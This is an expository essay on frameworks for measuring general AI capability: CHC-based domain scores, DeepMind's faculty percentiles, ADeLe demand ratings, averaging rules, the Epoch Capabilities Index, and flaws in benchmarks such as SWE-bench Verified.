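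One task for long-term memory storage gives the system a list of 10 to 20 words. The tester then gives it the equivalent of 48 hours of other experiences, opens a new session with internet search switched off, and asks for the words. The system should recall at least 90% of the list, and at least 90% of the words it gives should be correct. With a list of 20 words, it could forget two and add two wrong ones and still meet both standards.

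The table shows both published profiles. Each domain is worth ten points.

| Domain | Example of a task | GPT-4 (2023) | GPT-5 (2025) |
|---|---|---|---|
| General knowledge | Say what happens to a glass bottle dropped on concrete | 8 | 9 |
| Reading and writing | Find the typing errors in a document | 6 | 10 |
| Mathematics | Solve a calculus problem | 4 | 10 |
| On-the-spot reasoning | Work out an unstated sorting rule from feedback | 0 | 7 |
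| Working memory | Add a number to a list, then reverse the list | 2 | 4 |
| Long-term memory storage | Recall a phone number two days later | 0 | 0 |
| Long-term memory retrieval | List uses for a pencil in one minute | 4 | 4 |
| Visual processing | Find a path to the centre of a maze | 0 | 4 |
| Auditory processing | Say whether two rhythms are the same | 0 | 6 |
| Speed | Copy as much of a text as possible in 60 seconds | 3 | 3 |
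| Total | | 27 | 57 |

Many of the points depend on a threshold. On Raven's matrices, a pattern-completion test, a system gets one point for reaching the human median and two for reaching the 90th percentile. It takes the test twice, once in words and once in pictures. For visual reasoning, it must exceed 80% on each of five benchmarks, one of which tests reading clocks. A system that scored 79% on the clocks and 95% on the other four would get neither of the two available points.

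Thresholds make a profile easy to read, but they hide progress that doesn't cross them. GPT-4 and GPT-5 both got full marks for working memory with text, although GPT-5 can handle much longer documents. That improvement appears only in its reading score.

In August 2026 the website of Hendrycks and colleagues still gave scores only for GPT-4 and GPT-5. Todd, in *Do we already have AGI?*, guessed that GPT-5.4 would do better, especially on memory if it ran inside agent software, but doubted that it would get full marks in every domain. Progress in mathematics since GPT-5 could not raise the score, because the scale stops at the level of a highly proficient adult and GPT-5 already had all ten points for mathematics. According to the AGI Society's *Evaluating Recent Claims of AGI* (2026), OpenAI reports that GPT-6 Astra scored 97.6% on the hardest tier of FrontierMath, a set of extremely difficult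 mathematics problems.

Astra's score for memory storage would depend on how the tester applied the rule against external tools. Hendrycks and colleagues give internet search as their example of such a tool, so testers could disagree about whether notes that a product's own software keeps between sessions also count.

### Capability contortions

Hendrycks and colleagues are wary of such substitutes because a strength in one area can cover up a weakness in another, which they call a "capability contortion." Their main example is the context window, the amount of text a model can take into account at once. A model with no long-term memory can seem to have one if its developers keep the whole history of a project in the window.

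Suppose an assistant's context window holds a million words, and it reads 50,000 words of messages and documents a day. For 20 days it can refer to anything it has read, but on the 21st it has to drop something. A manager who tried the assistant for two weeks wouldn't see this limit and might conclude that it could run a six-month project. Long contexts are also expensive to process, and a model may overlook details in them. Hendrycks and colleagues test memory in a new session so that a model can't earn the memory points by relying on a large window.

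Their other example is internet search. GPT-5 got none of the four points for avoiding made-up facts, which require an error rate below 5% on short factual questions without tools. Search can hide this weakness because the system looks up facts it can't reliably recall. It can also hide that the system has no memory of private events, until a user asks about something that was never online, such as a conversation from the previous month.

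The word "contortion" suggests that there is a proper way to remember, and that claim needs defending. People write shopping lists, and Clark and Chalmers counted Otto's notebook as part of his memory. It is fairer to ask whether the substitute fails where the faculty would succeed. The context window does fail in this way after a few weeks. If a later system could search years of its own history quickly and accurately, users would have little reason to care that it was not remembering in the usual sense. They might still miss the other benefit of memory, which is getting better at new problems with practice. Stored demonstrations did not give this benefit to the small model that Lenton and colleagues tested.

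### DeepMind's percentile profiles

*Measuring Progress Toward AGI* (Burnell, Yamamori and colleagues, 2026), from Google DeepMind, draws its list of faculties from research on human thought rather than from the scores of AI systems. Ryan Burnell had used such scores in a 2023 analysis, which found three factors in language models' results. Shane Legg, another co-author, had once proposed with Hutter to measure any agent with a single number.

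Their list has eight basic faculties: perception, generation (producing text, speech or actions), attention, learning, memory, reasoning, metacognition and executive functions. Metacognition is knowledge and control of one's own thinking, such as knowing when one is unsure. Executive functions include planning and holding back an unsuitable response. The list also has two composite faculties, problem solving and social cognition, which each combine several of the others.

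To produce a profile, testers would first give the system many tasks for each faculty. The tasks should be private, so that the system can't have seen them in training, and an independent organisation should check the tasks and the results. The tasks should also vary in difficulty and format, because a system may do well or badly at multiple-choice questions for reasons unrelated to the faculty.

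Next, a representative sample of adults with at least a secondary education would do the same tasks with the same instructions and tools. The testers would then work out what percentage of these adults the system outperforms in each faculty. If the system scored higher than 620 out of 1,000 adults on the memory tasks, it would be at the 62nd percentile for memory.

Percentiles have the same meaning for every faculty, unlike Hendrycks and colleagues' points, where four for vision and four for working memory don't imply equal ability. But a percentile doesn't show how far ahead of other people's scores a system's score is, and percentiles near the top are based on few people. In a sample of 1,000, only ten are above the 99th percentile.

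Burnell and colleagues say that a system above the human median in all ten faculties can match at least half of the sample. This is true of each faculty separately, but few people would lose to the system in all ten. Suppose that people's scores are normally distributed and that every pair of faculties correlates at 0.5, about the figure for human tests. The share of people below the median in all ten is then:

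1 / (10 + 1) ≈ 9%

So if a system scored just above the median in every faculty, about 91% of people would still outscore it in at least one. By the same calculation, only about 9% of people are above the median in all ten. Burnell and colleagues describe a system that falls below the median in any faculty as having significant cognitive weaknesses, and by that standard the other 91% of people would have them too. Being above every median therefore requires a more even profile than most people have, but no outstanding ability.

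DeepMind's earlier framework, Levels of AGI (2023), rates a system on how many tasks it can do and how well it does them. As Todd explains, a general system is "competent" if it matches the 50th percentile of skilled people, "expert" if it matches the 90th, and superintelligent if it beats everyone. A 2025 update still placed existing systems at the lower level of "emerging AGI". The framework refers to a wide range of non-physical tasks without listing faculties, so it can't show what a system lacks.

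The frameworks also compare systems with different people. If 3% of adults in a sample can read Finnish, a system that translates it clumsily may outperform 97% of the sample while doing worse than every professional translator. The older framework would compare it with the translators. That comparison is more useful to an employer, but a representative sample better shows whether a system has ordinary human abilities.

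The 2026 paper contains profiles only of hypothetical systems, since many of the tests did not exist. Burnell and Kelly (2026), in *Measuring progress toward AGI*, announced a competition on Kaggle, Google's platform for data-science contests, to create tests for the five faculties with the largest gaps: learning, metacognition, attention, executive functions and social cognition. Entrants had from 17 March to 16 April to design tests and try them on leading models. Half of the $200,000 in prizes was for the two best entries in each category, and half was for the four best overall. The results were due on 1 June.

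### Rating the questions

ADeLe, short for "AI evaluation with Demand Levels", rates each question in a test on 18 scales. Each scale covers one thing a question may demand, such as attention, logical reasoning or knowledge of the natural sciences, and has a rubric, written by experts, that explains what low and high demand look like. Lexin Zhou, José Hernández-Orallo and colleagues released ADeLe in March 2025 and published it in *Nature* in 2026.

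Suppose a question asks how much of a drug to give a child of a certain weight. Its demands might be rated 1 for understanding the text, 2 for arithmetic and 4 for medical knowledge. If a system gets it wrong but usually gets questions right when they need the same arithmetic but less medical knowledge, lack of that knowledge is the likely reason. An ordinary benchmark would not show this because it records only whether the answer was right.

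After rating thousands of questions, the researchers can plot how often a system succeeds at each level of a demand. The system usually succeeds less often as the demand rises. They can summarise each curve by the level at which the system succeeds half the time, as METR does with task length. The 18 curves together form the system's profile.

The profile can then be used to predict whether the system will answer a new question correctly. The ADeLe Team evaluates these predictions with AUROC, the chance that a question the system answers correctly had a higher predicted probability of success than one it gets wrong. Suppose a system gets two questions right, with predictions of 0.9 and 0.6, and two wrong, with predictions of 0.7 and 0.2. There are four ways to pair a right answer with a wrong one, and the right answer has the higher prediction in three of them, so the AUROC is 0.75. Guessing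 gives 0.5 and perfect ordering gives 1.

| | Lowest of 15 models | Average | Highest |
|---|---|---|---|
| New questions from tasks used to build the predictor | 0.775 | 0.825 | 0.882 |
| Questions from tasks it had never seen | 0.732 | 0.797 | 0.851 |

Predictions were slightly worse on unfamiliar tasks for every model. This is the strongest evidence behind any of the three designs, because neither Hendrycks and colleagues nor DeepMind has shown that their profiles predict anything. But AUROC measures only how well the predictions are ordered, so a predictor could score well while being consistently too optimistic. The 15 models are also old. The most advanced was OpenAI's o1, and none was an agent that works for hours with tools.

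The ratings can also show whether a benchmark tests what its designers intended. The ADeLe Team used them to compare the abilities that 14 benchmarks were supposed to measure with those they did measure. SciBench, a set of science problems, did best, with 40% of the listed abilities both claimed and measured. The figure was zero for nine benchmarks, including questions from American university and law school entrance exams. These results depend on the team's own scales and standards, but they are another reason not to assume that a benchmark measures what its name suggests.

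The team chose its scales in advance because it doubts that factor analysis can find the abilities of AI systems. Factor analysis detects only differences between systems, so it can't detect an ability that all of them have or all of them lack. GPT-4 and GPT-5 both scored zero for memory storage, and an analysis of many such models would never produce a memory factor. The population of AI systems also changes every few months, whereas the structure of human abilities is stable. Both are good reasons to include abilities that no existing system has.

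The team goes too far in claiming that models with only one to three underlying capabilities cannot also have uneven profiles. Three models could score 60, 70 and 80 in mathematics and 20, 30 and 40 in vision. These scores are perfectly correlated, so a single factor would explain all the differences between the models, yet each model would be 40 points better at mathematics than at vision.

### Where the lists differ

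All three lists include reasoning and draw on research into human abilities, but they group the other faculties quite differently.

| | Hendrycks and colleagues | DeepMind | ADeLe |
|---|---|---|---|
| Speed | One of ten domains | Not a faculty, but measured on every task | No scale for a system's speed, but one for how long a task takes people |
| Attention | Part of reasoning and working memory | A basic faculty | One scale |
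| Social cognition | Divided among knowledge, vision and reasoning | A composite faculty | One scale |
| Memory | Three domains | One faculty, separate from learning | No scale |
| Knowledge | One domain, with mathematics and literacy separate | Part of memory | Five scales |
| Metacognition | No domain | A basic faculty | Three scales |

Hendrycks and colleagues include speed because CHC theory does. Their speed score counts thinking time against a model, which is partly why GPT-5, a generally better model, scored no higher on speed than GPT-4. DeepMind left speed off its list because speed also depends on hardware and network connections. The same model would respond faster on better chips without thinking any differently. But DeepMind recommends measuring speed on all tasks, because a self-driving car, for example, must recognise hazards in time to avoid them.

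Where a test draws the boundary around social cognition may make little difference. In one of Hendrycks and colleagues' examples, Mary picks up a can of crisps in a shop, and the system is asked whether she is likely to know that the crisps are mouldy. They count this as reasoning, while DeepMind would count it as social cognition. Hendrycks and colleagues also test whether a system can recognise facial expressions, but they count that as vision. A system would give the same answers under either classification, and if it failed, only the name of the weakness would change.

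How a test divides memory has more serious consequences. Hendrycks and colleagues separate working memory from long-term storage, so a large context window can earn points in one domain and none in the other. DeepMind regards the two as mechanisms of the human brain that may not apply to AI, and defines a single faculty by how much a system can keep track of, for how long and how accurately. By that definition, a large context window would count as good memory on an hour-long task. It might not on a six-month task, but only if the system failed to keep track of what it needed, regardless of the mechanism it used.

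People who disagree about these headings can still agree on many of the tasks underneath them, such as recalling a story, planning a trip and working out what someone else knows. Anybody can test and describe these abilities. The boundaries between broad faculties seem to be more a matter of choice. The ADeLe Team comes close to this view in finding that the initial list matters little if researchers use test results to work out which dimensions are relevant to a particular model. We would expect this if the scales, like Thurstone's factors, are axes that researchers can rotate.

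### Whether human faculties fit machines

One objection to these designs is that abilities that are correlated in people may not be correlated in machines. Hendrycks and colleagues accept part of this objection. They chose not to give reasoning extra weight, even though reasoning tests are good predictors of people's scores on other tests, because that correlation might not hold in AI systems. But psychologists also used correlations to decide which narrow abilities belong in the same broad one, so the same doubt applies to those groupings.

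GPT-5's detailed scores give some support to the objection, since it was strong in one part of a domain and hopeless in another.

| Domain | Strongest part | Weakest part |
|---|---|---|
| Auditory processing | Transcribing speech: 4 out of 4 | Speech sounds, rhythm and music: 0 out of 3 |
| Working memory | Text: 2 out of 2 | Sound: 0 out of 2 |
| Long-term memory retrieval | Producing ideas and words quickly: 4 out of 6 | Avoiding made-up facts: 0 out of 4 |
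| Speed | Reading, writing and arithmetic: 3 out of 3 | Seven other kinds of speed: 0 out of 7 |

A score of 6 for auditory processing is therefore a poor description of GPT-5. It would serve someone who needed transcripts very well, but not someone who needed help tuning a piano. In working memory, the division is between text and everything else, and part of the model's weakness in speed also comes from slow handling of pictures and sound. If psychologists had studied language models before people, they might have treated memory for text and memory for pictures as separate faculties. But thresholds can exaggerate such contrasts, one model is not enough to establish a pattern, and people have uneven profiles too.

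DeepMind replies that its list describes what a system accomplishes, not how. An examiner can check whether a taxi driver can reach the airport without knowing whether she remembers the route or reads a map. Similarly, a tester can check whether a system keeps track of a patient's history without assuming that it has anything like a human memory. The reply is convincing to the extent that AGI means a system that can do what people can do, since a list of what people can do is then the right place to start.

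It is less convincing when testers want to draw conclusions about new tasks. An examiner who wants to know whether the driver could also find the hospital needs to know how she reached the airport. A driver who can read a map probably could, while one who had memorised a single route might not. Burnell and colleagues want profiles to reveal weaknesses that will cause trouble in real work. Profiles can do this only if a system that fails the attention tests also tends to fail other tasks that need attention. That is true of people, but researchers have to check whether it is true of machines.

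Burnell and colleagues could check whether a faculty is real in AI systems by dividing its tasks into two halves. If it is, scores on one half should predict scores on the other better than they predict scores on other faculties. Epoch AI's comparison of benchmark categories was a rough test of this kind, and it found only weak clusters. Burnell and colleagues agree that their faculties need more such evidence, particularly on how each one relates to practical tasks. They also expect some human abilities to be irrelevant to AI and AI systems to have abilities with no human equivalent. They already depart from the human pattern by counting text as a separate form of perception, because people read with their eyes or fingers but a language model takes in text directly.

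DeepMind's definitions do not always separate what a system does from how it does it, either. Its definition of reasoning says that automatic pattern matching typically would not count. But two systems could give the same correct answers, one by applying logical rules and the other by matching patterns, and a list of their accomplishments would not distinguish them. Block's conversation machine raised the same problem. Testers can come closer to telling such systems apart by using unfamiliar questions, on which a system that matches patterns should do worse, but this is again a way of finding out how the system works.

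Attention, which DeepMind defines as focusing limited resources on what is relevant, poses a similar difficulty. A system that could process everything at once would not need to choose what to focus on, yet it might score perfectly on any test that involved ignoring distractions. On DeepMind's principle, it should get full marks for attention, even though it doesn't have that faculty in the human sense.

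### When a task needs several faculties

Burnell and colleagues want tasks that isolate a single faculty, but they also say that the faculties overlap and work together. Hardly any task uses only one faculty. Watching a film and answering questions about it requires sight, hearing, memory and some knowledge of the world. Hendrycks and colleagues put this task under working memory, although they recognise that it tests several abilities together.

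As a result, one missing ability can lower several scores. GPT-4 could neither see nor hear in their tests, so it lost all 20 points for visual and auditory processing, as well as the eight points for working memory that involve images or sound. Lacking these two abilities therefore lowered its total by 28 points. It got full marks for the part of working memory that used text, so its score of 2 out of 10 for working memory is not a sign of forgetfulness.

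A tester can partly separate the causes by changing one feature of a task at a time. When Haznitrama and colleagues added text to their picture-based box search, the results showed that GPT-5 had trouble with the pictures, not with remembering where it had looked.

The same method works for long-term memory. Suppose that two systems read a story and answer questions about it immediately and two days later.

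| | Immediately | Two days later |
|---|---|---|
| System A | 90% | 60% |
| System B | 60% | 60% |

A test given only after two days would give A and B the same memory score, even though A forgot a third of what it had understood of the story, while B understood less but forgot nothing. DeepMind's distinction between learning and memory depends on comparisons like this. Burnell and colleagues suggest that a system that can't take in a new fact has a learning problem, while one that takes it in and later loses it has a memory problem.

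ADeLe rates everything a question demands, so its tasks don't have to isolate an ability, but the questions must vary enough to separate the effects of different demands. If every question with difficult mathematics was also very long, researchers couldn't tell whether a system had failed because of the mathematics or the length. They would have to add short, difficult questions and long, easy ones.

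Tools make it even harder to isolate a faculty. Burnell and colleagues prefer to test the whole system, including its built-in tools, because companies often don't disclose how their products work and the parts may not be separable. They recognise that these tools can change which faculty a test measures. If a system can search the internet during a history test, the test measures how well it searches, not what it remembers. Letting the human comparison group search too is fairer, but then the test doesn't measure their memory either. If the company lets customers turn search off, the tester could run the test with and without it and report both results.

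## Combining many abilities into one score

To rank systems with different strengths, testers have to combine the scores in each system's profile. They usually take an average, and the kind of average they choose commits them to a view of how abilities work together.

### What an average assumes

Hendrycks and colleagues scored GPT-5 in ten domains, as a percentage of the points available in each. The scores are 90, 100, 100, 70, 40, 0, 40, 40, 60 and 30, with the zero for long-term memory storage. They report the arithmetic mean, 57, as the total. A geometric mean is the tenth root of the product of the ten scores, so the single zero would make the total zero.

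| Rule | GPT-5 | GPT-5 with 10 for memory storage | What can make up for a weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Arithmetic mean | 57 | 58 | Each point lost in one domain, by a point gained in another |
| Geometric mean | 0 | 49 | Halving one score, by doubling another |
| Lowest score | 0 | 10 | Nothing |

Raising general knowledge from 90 to 100 would also lift the arithmetic mean to 58, but it would leave the geometric mean at zero. The choice of mean therefore affects which ability a developer would work on next to raise the score.

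Adding scores makes sense when each ability is useful on its own. If an office uses a system to transcribe interviews and, separately, to check accounts, good transcription is valuable even if it checks accounts badly. Multiplying scores is better when a task needs several abilities together. Following a patient for six months takes reading, memory and reasoning, and a failure in any of them can ruin the result. The choice between an arithmetic and a geometric mean is therefore a choice between treating intelligence as a collection of separately useful faculties and treating the faculties as parts of one mechanism that all have to work.

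The United Nations faced a similar choice with its Human Development Index, which combines health, education and income. In 2010 it switched from an arithmetic to a geometric mean, so that high income could no longer fully make up for poor health.

Fourati (2025), in *A Coherence-Based Measure of AGI*, proposes replacing the plain mean with a whole family of means:

M_p = [(s₁^p + s₂^p + … + s_n^p) / n]^(1/p)

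Here s₁ to s_n are the scores, and p sets how far strengths can make up for weaknesses. When p is 1, the formula gives the arithmetic mean. As p approaches 0 it gives the geometric mean, and as p becomes very negative the result approaches the lowest score. Fourati averages the results for all values of p from −1 to 1. By this measure GPT-4 scores 7 and GPT-5 scores 24, compared with arithmetic means of 27 and 58. (He used an earlier version of GPT-5's profile, with a total one point higher.)

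He argues for a stricter rule because human abilities depend on one another, as reasoning does on working memory. That is a good reason to doubt the plain mean. He also points out that 24% is close to GPT-5's scores on ARC-AGI-2, which were about 10% and 18% for two versions of the model. This is weak support, because the combined score and the ARC-AGI-2 scores measure different things.

Strict rules also depend heavily on zeros, the least reliable scores in a profile. A system that narrowly missed every memory threshold would get the same zero as one that remembered nothing. Fourati replaces zeros with one millionth to keep his formula from collapsing. If that means a millionth of full marks, the geometric mean of the profile above is about 15, but it would be about 39 if zeros counted as 1%.

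The division into domains matters even more. Merging memory storage and retrieval into a single faculty, as Google DeepMind's list does, would give GPT-5 20% for long-term memory. The arithmetic mean of the resulting nine scores would be 61, close to the original 57, but the geometric mean would rise from 0 to 54. A tester who uses a strict rule therefore needs a good argument for how they divide the faculties.

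### How the Epoch Capabilities Index works

Averages are also hard to compare when systems have taken different tests. A model from 2023 may have scores only on easier benchmarks, and a newer model only on much harder ones, so the older model could have the higher average. Epoch AI's Capabilities Index avoids this problem by estimating each benchmark's difficulty and each model's capability at the same time.

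Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, set out the method. They assume that a model's score on a benchmark follows an S-shaped curve:

score = 1 / (1 + e^(−α(C − D)))

C is the model's capability, D is the benchmark's difficulty, and α is the benchmark's slope. A model whose capability equals the difficulty scores 50%. With a slope of 1, a model two units above the difficulty scores 88%, and a model one unit below it scores 27%. Scores flatten out near 100% for models far above the difficulty and near 0% for models far below it, so the benchmark can no longer separate the models within either group.

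The slope reflects how much the questions differ in difficulty. As *A benchmark is a sensor* explains, 1,000 equally hard questions can detect small differences between models whose ability is close to that difficulty, but not between models well above or below it. If the questions range from easy to hard, the benchmark covers a wider range of models but measures each less precisely.

Two models that have never taken the same test can be compared through a third model that has taken both of their tests. Suppose model A scores 50% on an old benchmark, model B scores 50% on a new one, and model C scores 88% on the old one and 27% on the new one. If both benchmarks have a slope of 1, C's capability is two units above the old benchmark's difficulty and one unit below the new one's, so the new benchmark is three units harder. B is therefore three units more capable than A.

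Ho and colleagues applied this reasoning to 179 models and 38 benchmarks at once. They had 1,324 scores, about a fifth of the possible combinations, and used a computer to search for the capabilities, difficulties and slopes that came closest to reproducing them. They left out models with scores on three or fewer benchmarks, because so few scores give little information about how the benchmarks compare. The public index now covers 41 benchmarks, according to Epoch AI's *Overview*. Epoch AI's *Methodology* describes a newer way of fitting the curves that also estimates the uncertainty.

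Benchmark scores don't determine where the combined scale starts or how large its units are, so researchers have to choose both. Ho and colleagues set zero at the difficulty of WinoGrande, an older test of common sense. For its public index, Epoch AI anchored the scale by setting Claude 3.5 Sonnet at 130 and GPT-5 at 150. Because zero is arbitrary, as it is in Celsius, it would be a mistake to call a model that scores 150 "15% better" than one that scores 130. A model's score can also shift slightly when Epoch AI adds data about other models.

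This method treats missing abilities differently than an average does. If every model fails a memory benchmark, the index rates that benchmark as very difficult, and no model's capability score falls much. GPT-5's zero for memory storage might therefore hardly affect its place on the index.

### What the index predicts and where it errs

A single score summarizes the abilities of language models surprisingly well. Ho and colleagues used about 60% of the models METR had tested to relate a model's capability score to its time horizon, the length of task it can complete half the time. They then predicted the horizons of the remaining models. Their predictions accounted for 85% of the variation in the logarithm of the horizon. Predictions from the science benchmark GPQA Diamond alone accounted for 75%, and the median for the 18 individual benchmarks with enough data was 62%.

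The index also reproduces most benchmark scores fairly closely. On average, it accounts for 81% of the variation in benchmarks with more than 40 scores. This is a less demanding test, because the index was calculated partly from those scores.

The index's prediction errors follow a pattern. Claude Sonnet 4.5 did better than predicted on SWE-bench Verified, a programming benchmark, while Gemini 2.0 Flash did worse. On GeoBench, which uses images, several Claude models did worse than predicted and Gemini models did better. Ho and colleagues take this as weak evidence that Anthropic concentrates on code and Google DeepMind on images, which fits the "Claudiness" that Burnham found in much the same data. A company that needs a model to read photographs would benefit from looking at these errors as well as the index.

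Other weaknesses come from the choice of data. Splitting one benchmark into two similar halves would roughly double its influence, even though the questions would be the same. Companies may publish only their best results, so Epoch AI adds results from its own tests and from independent leaderboards. When nearly every model fails a new benchmark, the benchmark's estimated difficulty is probably too high, because the scores lie on the flat part of the curve.

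The distances on the scale are less trustworthy than the order. With a slope of 1, a rise from 50% to 73% counts as one unit of progress, as does a rise from 73% to 88% or from 88% to 95%. These steps are equal only because Ho and colleagues chose that curve. *General capability—and capabilities generally—have no good y-axis* argues that other curves can fit the scores just as well and would space the models differently. It compares the index to IQ, whose units also come from a statistical convention.

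Ho and colleagues' own figures illustrate the problem. The best models gained about 0.55 units of capability a year, which makes a straight line on a graph. To convert capability into a time horizon, they used the formula:

time horizon = e^(3.69C − 4.58)

A steady gain of 0.55 units then multiplies the time horizon by about 7.6 every year, so the curve rises steeply. Both graphs plot the same models, so neither shape alone shows whether progress in intelligence is steady or explosive.

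Claims about changes in speed need similar caution. Ho and colleagues found that progress nearly doubled in speed around April 2024. But when they tried their method on simulated data with no acceleration, it falsely detected one 38% of the time on average. Designers also keep adjusting benchmarks to suit the latest models, so changes in the tests could partly explain an apparent change in the models.

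### Why people do not fit on the same scale

If a single scale could rank AI models, a model that beats another on one benchmark should beat it on all the others, apart from small errors. AI models fit this pattern closely enough for the index to be useful, but the pattern doesn't hold when people are compared with models. Most people score nearly full marks on ARC-AGI's grid puzzles, on which many models do poorly. On the science questions in GPQA Diamond, skilled people without training in the subject scored 22%, slightly below the 25% expected from guessing, while the best model scored 94.6%. These people would rank above many models on the puzzles but below them on the science questions, so no single position on the scale can be right.

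General-Purpose AI Policy Lab's *Mapping AI Capabilities to Human Expertise on the Rosetta Stone* tried to add people to the scale, but could do so only by leaving out benchmarks that people find easy. This removes most of the evidence that people outperform AI at anything. The lab warns that matching experts on this scale means only matching their accuracy on closed-ended questions.

A 2026 extension of this work replaced the single scale with four. Each person or model has four abilities, θ₁ to θ₄, and each benchmark gives them weights, a₁ to a₄. If b is the benchmark's difficulty and S is the same S-shaped curve as before, the formula is, in outline:

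expected score = guess + (1 − guess) × S(a₁θ₁ + a₂θ₂ + a₃θ₃ + a₄θ₄ − b)

Suppose a benchmark has four answer options, a difficulty of 3, and weights of 1 for the first two abilities and 0 for the others. The formula predicts the same score, 62.5% (0.25 + 0.75 × 0.5), for someone with abilities of 3 and 0 as for someone with abilities of 0 and 3. The formula lets one ability make up for another, as an arithmetic mean does. The researchers also tried a version that required every ability at once, but their calculations never converged. A mixed version converged only under heavy restrictions and made worse predictions. With so little data, this is weak evidence that abilities compensate for one another.

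Only 6% of the possible scores were available, and the average test-taker had about six. Many different sets of abilities fitted these scores equally well, so the researchers added two assumptions. They expected each new model in a family, such as successive versions of Claude Opus, to improve on the last unless the data showed otherwise. They also required some groups of people to be at least as good as others in all four abilities. An expert in a field, for example, could not be worse than a skilled generalist in any of them.

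With both assumptions, all ten runs of the calculation produced the same four abilities. The model also predicted held-out scores much better than a single scale did. The researchers named each ability after the benchmarks that depended on it most.

| Ability | Typical benchmarks | Best models compared with people, late August 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Fluid intelligence | ARC-AGI puzzles, visual physics | Probably above average people, below experts |
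| Scientific knowledge and reasoning | Graduate-level science questions | Above every group, including committees of experts |
| Agentic capabilities | Long software and office tasks | About level with skilled generalists |
| Older question answering | Simple science and reading questions | Unknown, because nobody has run these tests on the newest models |

These results make more sense than a single ranking, but they were not stable across runs. In four of the ten runs, the positions of the human groups shifted, and the best models scored lower than average people in fluid intelligence. The assumption about experts also builds something like a general factor into the human scores, because it treats an expert chemist as at least as good at grid puzzles as a generalist. That assumption may account for part of the experts' lead in fluid intelligence.

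The models' lead in science also needs careful interpretation. On one set of chemistry questions, experts in the field averaged 43%, while the best model scored 81%. The researchers suspect that success on such questions depends more on wide recall than on the ability to do research. If so, the name "scientific knowledge and reasoning" is partly misleading, and no statistical method could have corrected that.

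### Whether a benchmark measures what its name says

Every combined score has this problem because its parts do. In *Measuring what Matters* (2025), Bean, Kearns and colleagues examined how well benchmark designers deal with it. Twenty-nine experts reviewed 445 articles, all from leading conferences, that each introduced or substantially changed a benchmark for language models. In each article, the reviewers looked for the ability the designers wanted to measure, the task, the scoring rule and the claims the designers made. In GSM8K, for example, the ability is multi-step mathematical reasoning, the task is to solve school arithmetic word problems, and the scoring rule is an exact match with the right answer.

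| Finding | Share |
|---|---|
| Articles that define what they measure | 78.2% |
| Definitions that are contested | 47.8% |
| Benchmarks made up entirely of artificial tasks | 28.5% |
| Articles with uncertainty estimates or statistical tests | 16.0% |
| Articles with evidence of construct validity | 53.4% |

Nearly half of the articles gave no evidence that their benchmark measured the ability in question. The exact percentages are somewhat uncertain, because two reviewers reading the same article agreed only moderately. The review also stops at 2024, so it leaves out many newer benchmarks that companies now report.

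Benchmark designers often borrow problems from AIME, an American mathematics competition that students take without calculators. The problems use numbers that keep the arithmetic simple, so a high score doesn't show that a model can handle large numbers. A benchmark that demands answers in a strict format may partly measure whether a model can follow formatting rules. Bean and colleagues recommend testing such side skills separately and adjusting for them.

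Deborah Raji and colleagues had raised a deeper objection in *AI and the Everything in the Whole Wide World Benchmark* (2021). They argued that researchers had treated benchmarks like ImageNet, a collection of labelled photographs, and GLUE, a set of language tasks, as measures of general progress in vision or language. Both contain a limited set of tasks that particular people chose for practical reasons, and no such set can represent everything. The title refers to a children's book in which Grover, a Sesame Street character, visits a museum that claims to contain everything in the whole wide world but has a last door, labelled "everything else", that leads outside.

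Their objection is convincing against anyone who reads a high score as proof of general ability. It is weaker against the narrower claim that scores on a varied set of tests predict scores on other tests. Ho and colleagues' predictions of METR's time horizons support that claim for AI models, though METR's software tasks are a small part of "everything else".

Even a benchmark with a narrow, well-defined task can go wrong. SWE-bench Verified contains 500 real problems from open-source Python projects. To solve one, a model has to change the code so that it passes tests the model can't see. OpenAI produced this version in 2024, with three software engineers checking each problem. By early 2026 the best score was 80.9%, and progress had slowed.

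In February 2026, OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* reported a new audit of the 138 problems that the company's o3 model had not solved consistently in 64 attempts. At least six engineers reviewed each problem, and the audit found serious flaws in at least 59.4% of them. In 35.5% of the problems, the tests required details that the problem never mentioned. One test imported a function named get_annotation, so a correct solution that gave the function any other name failed. In another 18.8%, the tests checked for features that the problem didn't describe. One problem described a single bug, but its tests covered three.

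The audit found about 82 flawed problems, 16% of the benchmark's 500. It covered the problems most likely to be faulty, so it doesn't show that most of the benchmark is bad. But 82 flawed problems are enough to distort comparisons among the highest scores. If nobody could solve them except by luck or prior knowledge, an excellent programmer would score at most about 84%, and the record was already close to that.

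Models sometimes had prior knowledge of the problems. GPT-5.2 solved 31 problems that OpenAI considered almost impossible. In its written reasoning for one of them, it mentioned a setting that the problem hadn't specified but that a later version of the software had introduced. OpenAI also questioned GPT-5.2, Claude Opus 4.5 and Gemini 3 Flash about the benchmark, and all three could reproduce exact details of some problems or solutions. Because faulty tests had lowered the scores and memorization had raised them, a model's total no longer showed how well it could program.

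This also makes the index's errors harder to interpret. A model that does better than expected on SWE-bench Verified may be unusually good at programming, or it may have seen more of the answers. OpenAI recommended a newer benchmark, SWE-bench Pro, but NeuronFeed's *OpenAI finds 30% of SWE-Bench Pro coding tasks contain evaluation flaws* reports that OpenAI later found serious faults in about 30% of the benchmark's 731 public tasks.

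### Choosing between a score, a profile and a trial

A single score is the right way to track many models over several years. Checking whether open models are catching up requires a common scale, and errors in individual benchmarks partly cancel out when the score combines 40 benchmarks. But the score is a poor measure of a specialised model, which may rank low overall and still be the best available at its one job.

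A profile suits a developer who wants to know what to fix, or a buyer with firm requirements. A clinic could set a minimum for each ability it needs and reject any system that falls below one of them, without deciding how much better memory would make up for worse vision.

Neither instrument can show that a system will do a particular job well. Hendrycks and colleagues say that their score does not directly predict automation, and the *ADELE technical blog* points out that benchmarks assume test conditions will match real use, which is rarely true for a general-purpose system. The clinic should therefore try the assistant on real but closed cases, with its own records, software and staff, and have doctors judge the results. This trial needs no averaging rule, because the job determines whether a strength makes up for a weakness. However, it is slow and expensive, and the clinic would have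 to repeat it for each new job or model version.
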